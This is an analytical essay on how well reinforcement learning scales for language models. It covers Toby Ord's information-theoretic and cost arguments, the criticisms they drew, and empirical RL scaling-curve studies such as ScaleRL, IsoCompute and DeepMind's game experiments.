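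Progress then seemed to jump with Mythos Preview. Todd estimated from Anthropic's own index that the model represented six months of progress in two, with a horizon of about 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's suite. He thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run, which the company could not repeat at that rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, a sign that it was a much larger model. He also considered that models might be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, in which case a model that could manage a project lasting weeks might soon manage one lasting months. One reader doubted this, pointing out that a junior developer who can finish a feature in a few weeks is not necessarily ready to lead a project for years.

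The slowdown forecast in *METR Time Horizons* had not appeared by November. A doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly the pace it had called temporary, and about twice as fast as the pace it expected for the end of 2026. Progress at Anthropic may even have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half.

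The prediction that progress will slow in 2027 could still prove right. Companies rarely disclose how much of their training budget goes to RL. RL may have had more room to grow in 2026 than the analysis assumed, or gains from larger base models and better methods may have made up for slower growth in RL compute.

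## October 2025: Toby Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

A trend in time horizons can continue only as long as someone can pay for each doubling. In autumn 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, tried to estimate that cost in two essays. In the first, he argued that RL gives a model very little information per unit of compute. In the second, he used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much extra RL a given improvement takes, and concluded that the gains from scaling RL with relatively little compute were nearly over.

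### Bits per token and bits per attempt

The first essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), measures information in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a token of pretraining text can teach a model at most about that much information. The average is lower because some tokens are much more common than others, and lower still once the model can predict most words from their context. Ord estimates the average at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

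As a check, he assumed that GPT-4 had about 10¹² parameters, enough to store 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that OpenAI trained it on about 10¹³ tokens. That leaves room for 3 bits per token. The close match surprised him, and he guessed that waste in learning and waste in storage roughly cancel out.

RL with a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, and only once the attempt is over. Ord estimated that models like o1 trained on attempts of more than 10,000 tokens. That works out to at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. The gap is wider for agents. METR let o3 use 16 million tokens on each task, and Ord guessed that about a million of those were the model's own output. Training on tasks that long would supply about three million times less information per token than pretraining.

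Even one bit per attempt is a maximum. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result of an attempt carries this many bits on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 1%, a success provides 6.6 bits of information and a failure provides about 0.015 bits. Because 99 attempts in 100 fail, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit, 10,000-token attempts | Tokens per bit, million-token attempts |
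|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 21,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 12 million |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 880,000 | 88 million |

Bay and Yearick's analysis of GRPO also suggests that the best training tasks are those the model solves half the time, because updates are largest then. The formula is symmetrical, so making a fairly reliable model very reliable also takes a lot of compute. Ord notes that many practical uses need success rates above 99%, where each attempt provides little information.

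### What a bit is worth

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. A grader that awards partial credit can supply more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Bits also differ in value. Information about whether a solution worked is always relevant to the task, while much pretraining text is of little use to anyone.

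*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that o3 scored 149 on a capability scale where GPT-4o scored 127, although the two models had about the same pretraining loss (error in predicting unseen text). By a simple count of bits of information, RL should have added almost nothing to o3.

An experiment at Meta shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model substantially by changing very little information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) count information much as Ord does, with k attempts at a problem supplying at most k × H(p) bits. They used GRPO to train only 13 numbers, which can be stored in as little as 26 bytes (208 bits), in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. This raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all of its parameters raised the average to 55.2%,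 so training just 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of that gain.

When training could change only 13 numbers, the model reached 91% on school arithmetic with RL but only 83% with imitation. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper gives starting scores of both 76% and 88%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation has to learn everything in a worked solution, including its wording, whereas the reward in RL isolates what matters for getting the answer right.

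A model can't learn much new mathematics from 208 bits, so the training must have drawn mainly on what Qwen already knew, possibly including memorised problems. A low information rate is therefore a weak objection to RL that draws out existing abilities, but a more serious one if RL has to teach a model what pretraining left out.

Ord proposed a different explanation for how RL succeeds despite its low information rate. RL may teach narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. DeepMind had hoped its early Atari agents would carry skills from one game to the next, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expected RL to bring fewer of the unplanned abilities that had surprised the developers of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly support this, since training on mathematics improved some unrelated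 skills and damaged others.

### Two slopes on OpenAI's charts

Ord's second essay, *How well does RL scale*, builds on a companion piece, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, which compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with its likely predecessor. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. RL made those longer chains useful and added only about 1% to the cost of training, but a chain 30 times as long makes every answer about 30 times as expensive.

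He then asked what would happen as developers used more RL. OpenAI had published two charts for o1, one showing RL compute and the other showing compute used for thinking. Their compute axes had no numbers, but Ord judged that each covered a hundredfold increase. A labelled version later confirmed this, and he included it in his November 2025 paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which was based on the essay. A third chart, from the launch of o3, covered a wider range of RL compute.

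| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, thinking | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute at 16.5 points per tenfold increase, or about 7,400 times as much at the o3 chart's 15.5 points. Ord gets 10,000 by treating the slope for RL as half the slope for thinking. By this rule, multiplying RL compute by some factor helps about as much as multiplying thinking by the square root of that factor, so 10,000 times as much RL helps about as much as 100 times as much thinking.

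Comparisons between models seemed to fit the rule. After roughly ten times more RL, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on bug fixing and science questions. But OpenAI hasn't published how much RL went into GPT-5, and Ord's figure of another tenfold increase is what the rule would predict, so comparing GPT-5 with o3 can't confirm the rule.

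The charts also may not fully separate the effects of training and longer thinking. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during RL. If o1's did too, some of the rise on the RL chart came from longer thinking, and the gain from RL at a fixed answer length was smaller than the rise on the chart.

### From 100 to a million

Ord finally compares RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Citing Jones's work on Hex and an analysis by Epoch AI, Ord estimates that matching such a jump through longer thinking alone would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, matching it through RL would take 1,000², or a million, times more RL compute.

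The calculation squares its inputs, so small changes in them have a large effect on the result. In Jones's own estimate, 15 times as much search could replace 10 times as much training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, estimated in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a language model with a tenth of the training would need about 25 times as much thinking to compensate.

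| Source of the ratio | Thinking equal to 100 times more training | RL equal to 100 times more training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 225 times | about 51,000 times |
| MIRI, language models | about 630 times | about 400,000 times |
| Ord's rounded figure | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

No developer could soon afford even the lowest of these, so the range doesn't make a GPT-sized jump from RL compute alone feasible. But it shows that "a million" is a rough guess that could be off by a factor of 20 even if the slopes are right.

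Jones's Hex experiments are also an awkward comparison because their training was itself RL, through self-play. Ten times more of that training was worth 15 times more search, whereas on OpenAI's charts ten times more RL is worth only three times more thinking. The lower ratio must therefore come from how developers applied RL to language models, or from the tasks, rather than from RL in general.

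### When ten times more RL stops being cheap

A tenfold increase in RL adds only 9% to the total cost of training when RL starts at 1% of pretraining, but it multiplies the total by 5.5 when RL already costs as much as pretraining. If each stage costs $100 million, for example, the increase adds $900 million. Each further tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by almost ten.

In his essay, Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so scaling RL much further would substantially raise the total cost. Another millionfold increase would require replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and running them on five years' worth of the world's electricity.

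Even by Ord's own rule, more RL can still be worth buying just after parity. In the example above, a developer could spend $900 million on ten times more RL or get the same improvement by letting the model think about 3.2 times as long. If running the model for its users costs $500 million over its lifetime, the longer thinking adds about $1.1 billion, so RL is cheaper. The two options cost the same when running the model costs about $420 million. The next tenfold increase in RL adds $9 billion, which pays off only if running the model would otherwise cost more than about $4.2 billion. A company with more customers can justify more RL because it pays for training only once, but its number of customers must keep multiplying for each further tenfold increase to pay off.

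Ord's wording became more cautious between versions. In October he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from 10 times more RL. In the November paper he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more. He also suggested in October that the field may already "have lost" an effective way to turn compute into intelligence. He later said this was stronger than he intended, and in the paper he wrote that the field "may be losing" one.

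### Some scores are out of reach without more training

RL training can be equated with a given amount of extra thinking only for scores that a model can reach either way. One critic asked Ord whether xAI could have matched Grok 4 by letting a version with 10,000 times less RL think 100 times longer. If that version stops improving long before that point, no amount of thinking can make up for the missing training.

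Later evidence suggests that such limits are common. In its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed that thinking is often the cheaper option when it works, but said that RL also makes possible tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of thinking. METR (2026) likewise reports some reason to think that new models can reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones, no matter how much was spent.

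The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this by giving models 10 to 1,000 times the tokens that benchmarks usually allow (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The main experiment compared three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 line on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and the paper also included earlier results from cybersecurity tests. Newer models usually scored higher at large token budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably.

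In some of these runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and could try again, up to 999 times. Most real work offers less help than that, though McFadyen and colleagues also ran the main tests without such feedback. The larger difficulty for the argument about RL is that successive models differ in pretraining and much else, so the results show that better models get more out of extra thinking, but not how much of the improvement came from RL.

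In his replies to critics, Ord agreed that RL lets models make use of longer thinking, and said most of its value came from this. But that means a developer pays for RL during training and again for longer thinking every time someone uses the model. He doubted that customers would cover these costs. Many people pay about $1 a day for AI, and few would pay $1,000 a day for a thousand times more thinking. He thought $10 a day was near the limit for most consumers, though some businesses might pay far more for coding.

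### Longer thinking or larger tasks?

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons the cost of running models can rise. Models may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do, or they may need more compute for a task of the same size. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to human labour.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that larger tasks explain at least some of the increase. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. On one simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. If this relationship holds, a task ten times as long would cost about ten times as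 much, whether a model or a person does it.

Measured progress also depends on the token limit. For the best models, raising the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, increased AISI's estimate of the 80% time horizon in cybersecurity about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. The trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Rapid growth in time horizons is therefore compatible with Ord's argument, since he expected longer thinking to provide much of the remaining progress.

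### Why a low information rate doesn't flatten the curve

Ord presented the small number of bits in RL as a natural fit with its shallow slope, but the mathematics doesn't support a direct link. Suppose a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that a second training method learns 10,000 times less from the same compute. Its score is:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀(compute)

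The curve moves down by 4b points, but its slope is still b. Each further tenfold increase gains as much as it would with the more efficient method. The inefficiency can explain a shallower slope only if it gets worse as training goes on.

A reader made this objection and suggested longer attempts as one possible cause. Ord agreed and calculated how much they could explain. In DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, attempts grew by roughly one token per training step. If their length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be with attempts of constant length.

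That is enough to account for a factor of two. But Ord's full chain of estimates implies that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, and the growing number of attempts explains only part of that. The reader who raised the problem thought the true figure was more likely one and a half to two times as many, which would mean a GPT-sized jump takes between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, rather than a million. Once RL compute already matches pretraining compute, that increase is still very large, though no longer absurd.

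If that explanation is right, developers may be able to fix the problem by limiting how long attempts become. A shortage of good tasks may also have flattened the curve, because a model gains less from practising on problems that poorly match the test. When RL runs were tiny, adding compute was much cheaper than collecting more tasks. As compute gets expensive, better tasks become a better use of money than more compute, and the slope may improve.

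### Better methods and falling prices

Epoch AI also questioned how much anyone could conclude from a few points on one company's charts. The labelled chart resolves part of this criticism, and the o3 chart extends the evidence over a 10,000-fold range. Ord also argued that other companies' models were about as good as OpenAI's, so their RL probably didn't scale much better. But his RL slopes still come from one company and one kind of mathematics exam, and other companies could have reached similar results with different amounts of RL.

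The slope also depends on the training method. In one smaller study of RL scaling, an improved recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute. If a change of that size carried over to the largest models, ten times more RL would be worth about as much as ten times more thinking, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to about 100. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and that methods and tasks had probably improved considerably since o3. Companies keep most of those details private, so it is unknown how much more RL the leading companies need in 2026 to match the gain from a given increase in thinking.

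The cost of reasoning is also falling. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost was still only about a third of o4-mini's. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold per year. At that rate, it would take about a year and a half to two years to offset the thirtyfold increase in cost per answer that Ord found in early reasoning models.

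Some of the saving comes from distillation, which trains a smaller model on a strong model's reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models tend to be more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

Falling prices help with tasks that models can already do, but they help less for a company at the frontier, which will want to spend the savings on longer thinking. Ord thought falling prices would determine how fast thinking could increase, and that developers could increase it about threefold a year without charging customers more. Epoch AI's estimate implies a five- to tenfold increase. Either way, progress through longer thinking could continue without ever-higher prices, at a rate that depends on better chips and algorithms.

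### Thinking for longer than in training

*e3* (2025), a paper on training models to explore, reported that most reasoning models of the time did not keep improving when they thought for much longer than the token limit used in their training. The researchers got models to keep improving past that limit by training them to chain steps such as proposing, checking and refining an answer, and to try several ideas before settling on one.

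By late 2026, some models could go much further. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) calls this "compute extrapolation". If RL training used chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens, an early reasoning model such as o1 or R1 would probably gain nothing from using a million tokens, while a model with compute extrapolation would keep improving. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master this only within the previous year, and perhaps only in some fields.

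Tillman defines the training limit, N, so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. This excludes a few unusually long attempts, since a model can't have learned much from them. Tillman uses two numbers to describe performance beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The slope is the gain past N divided by the gain that the earlier curve would predict. If each tenfold increase in compute below N added ten points, and a model's score rises from 50% at N to 55% at ten times N, the slope is 0.5.

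Outsiders usually can't measure either number, because companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training. AISI's budgets were 10 to 1,000 times those of ordinary benchmarks, but that doesn't show they exceeded the models' training limits. Still, AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, and made progress that earlier models could not. A developer that trained on many attempts of that length would use a billion tokens on each and get at most one bit of information from it. The model more likely learned from shorter attempts and carried on working in the same way.

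Compute extrapolation most weakens Ord's argument about information for very long tasks, where the argument had seemed strongest. If a model can learn from attempts of 10,000 tokens and then work productively for a million, its developer gets up to 100 times more information per training token than by training on million-token attempts. But the developer still has to pay for a million tokens each time someone gives the model such a task, so this approach relies even more on the inference scaling that Ord expected to dominate.

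It may also work better in some fields than in others. Tillman expects higher ceilings where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. AISI's results fit this expectation. Scores kept rising with larger budgets on many tasks where models could run code or test an attack, but on a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

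## October 2025 to October 2026: measured scaling curves

Ord had to estimate the returns to RL from a few points on OpenAI's charts. In October 2025, the month his essay appeared, Khatri and colleagues published experiments that measured them directly. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train language models with RL, tracked the scores as compute grew, and tested whether they could predict the rest of a run from its early part. Other groups have since tried different formulas, compute budgets and kinds of task.

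### The ScaleRL experiments

Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. In a standard training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each of them 16 times every 100 steps. Its score was the share of correct attempts.

The researchers first compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed its components one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. They then used the full recipe to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and Meta's larger Llama 4 Scout for about half that.

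The longest run took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero but used newer chips. At $10 per GPU-hour, it would have cost $1 million, while xAI may have spent roughly $245 million on RL for Grok 4. Applying the results to the leading companies' models therefore means extrapolating a long way.

### An S-curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted each run with this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

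C is the compute used so far, and R(C) is the success rate at that point. R₀ is the starting success rate. A is the ceiling, the rate that training would approach with unlimited compute, so A − R₀ is the most that training can add. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

Suppose a model starts at 0.2, its ceiling is 0.6, B is 1 and the midpoint is 1,000 GPU-hours. After 10,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 0.1, so the score is 0.2 + 0.4/1.1, or about 0.564.

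| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.236 | |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.164 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 | 0.164 |
| 100,000 | 0.596 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.600 | 0.004 |

If B were 2, the model would reach 0.596 after 10,000 hours instead of 100,000, but it still could not pass 0.6. If the ceiling were 0.7 and B were 1, it would reach 0.695 after 100,000 hours.

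Rearranging the formula shows why the gains end so abruptly:

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain already made divided by the gain still available. In the 100,000-hour run, B was 1.70, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied this ratio by about 50. Once a model has made most of its possible gain, another tenfold increase produces nearly all of the remaining gain.

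### How well early training predicted the end

For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and then let training continue to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the fitted curve, which had a ceiling of 0.645. The ceiling was the same whether the fit began at 1,500 hours or at 5,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, was much less stable, with a predicted ceiling of 1.0 when the fit began at 1,500 hours and 0.74 when it began at 5,000. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the scores up to 45,000.

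These tests were easier than they sound. By the fitted values, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its possible gain when the prediction began and 98% when the run ended. The Scout run was at about 90% when its prediction began, and a standard 16,000-hour run was at about 90% at its halfway point. The results show that a curve that has started to flatten keeps flattening as the formula predicts, but not that a developer could find the ceiling from the first tenth of a run.

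Repeating the standard run three times gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.02, so smaller differences between recipes mean little.

### What raised the ceiling

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint, GPU-hours | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batches of 2,048 attempts instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
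| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Model size made the largest difference. Scout beat the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling, but they slowed the early part of training. After 10,000 hours, the standard run had made 93% of its possible gain, while the run with longer answers had made only 44%. A developer who compared the two in a short experiment would probably have picked the standard run, which had the lower ceiling.

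Some technical details mattered as much as these larger choices. In ScaleRL, one group of chips generates the attempts and another updates the model, and their software computes slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so even small differences can harm training. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A newer update formula called CISPO also reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO, a variant of GRPO. DAPO stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far, while CISPO limits the token's influence but keeps learning from it.

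Other choices, such as how the software averages the updates from different attempts and how it scales the advantages, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Sending new parameters to the generating chips immediately, instead of waiting for them to finish a batch, also made training much more efficient.

The distinction became less clear when Khatri and colleagues removed ingredients from the finished recipe one at a time. Going back to DAPO or to lower numerical precision changed the ceiling by no more than the 0.02 margin of error, and mostly made training less efficient. Several ingredients probably prevent the same kinds of instability, so the others can compensate when one is missing. The precision fix still helped Scout.

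ScaleRL also reached a higher ceiling than the four published recipes in the comparison, including DeepSeek's version of GRPO, which became unstable after about 6,000 hours. This supports one objection to Ord's estimates, that slopes measured with early recipes may not hold for later ones.

### A straight line fits just as well, for a while

Several groups use a simpler formula, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, as in OpenAI's o1 charts:

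R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain per tenfold increase in compute. This log-linear law has no ceiling, so the choice of formula greatly affects long-range forecasts. Over a short range, the two formulas are hard to tell apart. In the next table, the S-curve comes from the earlier example, and the straight line passes through its values at 500 and 2,000 hours.

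| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2,000 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 4,000 | 0.520 | 0.533 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 | 0.621 |
| 100,000 | 0.596 | 0.843 |

Doubling the compute beyond the fitted range separates the predictions by only 1.3 points, which benchmark noise could easily hide. By 100,000 hours, they are 25 points apart. The straight-line prediction must also fail eventually, since it passes 100% before a million hours.

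In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on their Qwen models. They fitted the laws to the first 200 training steps, where both matched the scores almost perfectly, and then compared the predictions with scores up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained from the same base on mathematics and code began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks than for mathematics.

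Cheng and colleagues then proved that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range in a simplified model where RL shifts probability toward strategies that work. A close fit to either is therefore weak evidence about what happens far beyond the data. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the S-curve to a system that proves theorems, and likewise treats the estimated ceiling as a supplement to long runs because nobody can observe the true limit.

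### Meta's curve for Muse Spark

Large companies have published few RL curves since OpenAI's chart for o3. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the April announcement of a new reasoning model, includes two. The first shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. The second shows accuracy rising smoothly on tasks outside the training data. Microsoft AI reported a similar log-linear rise for MAI-Thinking-1.

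Meta argues that the rise in pass@16 shows that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of its reasoning. This is encouraging because Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did worse than their base models when given many attempts. But their tests used hundreds or thousands of attempts, so 16 are too few for a comparison. Meta also measured pass@16 on problems the model had trained on.

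The curves don't show how much compute each gain required, because Meta measured RL in steps and gave no compute totals, and the compute in a step can change during training. Muse Spark's reward included a penalty for long thinking. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later gave longer answers again. The charts are evidence that a large company can run RL stably and get steady gains, but they don't show how close the model was to a ceiling.

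### More pretraining makes the slope steeper

Khatri and colleagues started their standard runs from the same model, so they could not measure how pretraining affects the curve. Shen and colleagues measured this effect in chess, where they could repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then used RL on puzzles with one correct solution. They chose the straight-line formula because most of their runs ended before any bend appeared.

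Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. At the largest RL budget, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by final score. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The slope of the curve therefore depends partly on pretraining, so a developer who improves both stages together can do better than a curve from one base model would suggest.

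The best share of total compute for RL also rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. When Shen and colleagues used their formula to simulate larger budgets, the best share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. These figures are for success on the first attempt. With 16 attempts, RL barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

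A smaller experiment in mathematics showed the same pattern. Shen and colleagues compared 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and found that the later versions scored higher and improved faster under RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes a similar benefit for Cursor's commercial coding model. Cursor continued pretraining an open model on code before starting RL, and found that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL.

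### More problems, more attempts or more updates?

A developer with a fixed RL budget has to divide it. If compute is the total number of attempts, then:

compute = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

With a total of about 1.6 million attempts and 32 problems in each update, the model gets 6,400 updates if it makes 8 attempts per problem. If it makes 512 attempts per problem, it gets only 100 updates, but each one is based on 64 times as many attempts.

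In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best way to divide a compute budget. They trained three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems sorted by how often the model could already solve them. With small budgets, few attempts per problem and many updates worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts rose, then levelled off. On problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at about 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better. On problems with an initial success rate of about 6% or less, it levelled off sooner.

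Part of the reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this happens in 92% of groups of 8 but in fewer than 1% of groups of 512. Extra attempts also reduced interference, in which progress on some problems makes the model worse at others. With few attempts per problem, the model's success rate fell to nearly zero on some problems it could originally solve.

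On the easier problems, the extra attempts mainly helped the model solve a problem every time instead of most of the time. On the harder ones, they increased the number of problems it could solve at all. But on problems that the original model had failed 128 times in a row, more attempts widened the range of problems solved but lowered the average score, because so much of the compute went to problems that still gave no training signal.

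The number of problems per update made little difference within a moderate range. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered either, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed. *IsoCompute Playbook* reported larger effects over a much wider range of attempts.

### Power laws in two video games

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small experiments can predict the right settings for much larger ones. The Google DeepMind study used game-playing networks, not language models, and trained them from scratch on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. Both games generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising them.

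Zheng and colleagues compared agents by having them play the same 1,024 levels and counting the higher score on each level as a win. They turned the results into Elo ratings, which rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Average game scores were much harder to extrapolate. The best model size and batch size followed power laws, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplied each by a fixed factor.

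| Effect of ten times more compute | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size (operations per frame) | × 2.8 | × 2.7 |
| Best batch size | × 2.5 | × 1.8 |
| Elo rating | + 241 | + 224 |

The researchers fitted the performance law on runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations. With ten times more compute, the predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points. With a hundred times more, both agents fell about 80 Elo points short of the prediction, as if they had received a little less than half the compute. That is still a useful forecast so far beyond the fitted runs. The large Craftax run scored 54.0% of the maximum, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, though it used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent.

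These straight lines are not evidence that RL on language models has no ceiling. Elo measures strength relative to other agents and has no built-in maximum, whereas a success rate can't exceed 100%. Jones's Hex players also gained Elo steadily until they reached perfect play.

The trend in Craftax also had an irregularity. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost at 3 × 10¹⁴, and won again at 10¹⁵. The likely cause is a change in what the agents were learning. They first became good at fighting, then discovered that entering a dungeon earned more reward and stopped fighting on the first level. Since they were replacing one skill with another, they did not need a larger network, and a smaller one let them play more games with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect every RL environment to follow a scaling law.

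*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger language models learn more efficiently from RL on mathematics, but that the gains shrink as models grow and efficiency approaches a limit.

### A ceiling on a fixed set of tasks

Khatri and colleagues state that their formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. One pass through their problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a 16,000 GPU-hour run went through them at least ten times. The supply of useful problems also shrank during training, because ScaleRL permanently dropped any problem the model had solved at least 90% of the time, and the model learned nothing from problems it always failed. A model that runs short of useful problems will level off even if the training method could have taught it much more. Cheng, Xie and colleagues saw this when they cut one set from 6,000 problems to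 500. The model began to overfit, and increasing the number of attempts stopped helping sooner.

New tasks can therefore add gains that more practice on the old ones can't. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that using ten times as many environments cut the error that training could remove to about 39% of its previous level. Ten times as many tasks cut it to 55%, and ten times as many attempts at the same tasks cut it to 78%. The runs with more environments or tasks used the same number of attempts and updates as the others, so the improvement came from variety rather than extra compute. Adding environments also has diminishing returns, as *Agent-World* (2026) found when increasing their number from 500 to about 2,000.

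If developers keep adding harder tasks, progress could consist of a series of S-curves, with each new set of tasks producing gains as the curve for the last one flattens. The time horizon could keep growing without a fixed limit, as long as developers could pay for each new set. The ceiling on any one set would then matter less than how much more compute each set takes than the last. In Jones's Hex experiments, each step up in board size took seven times as much compute. The language-model experiments don't provide a comparable figure, because they measured progress within a set of tasks rather than the compute needed to move to a harder one.

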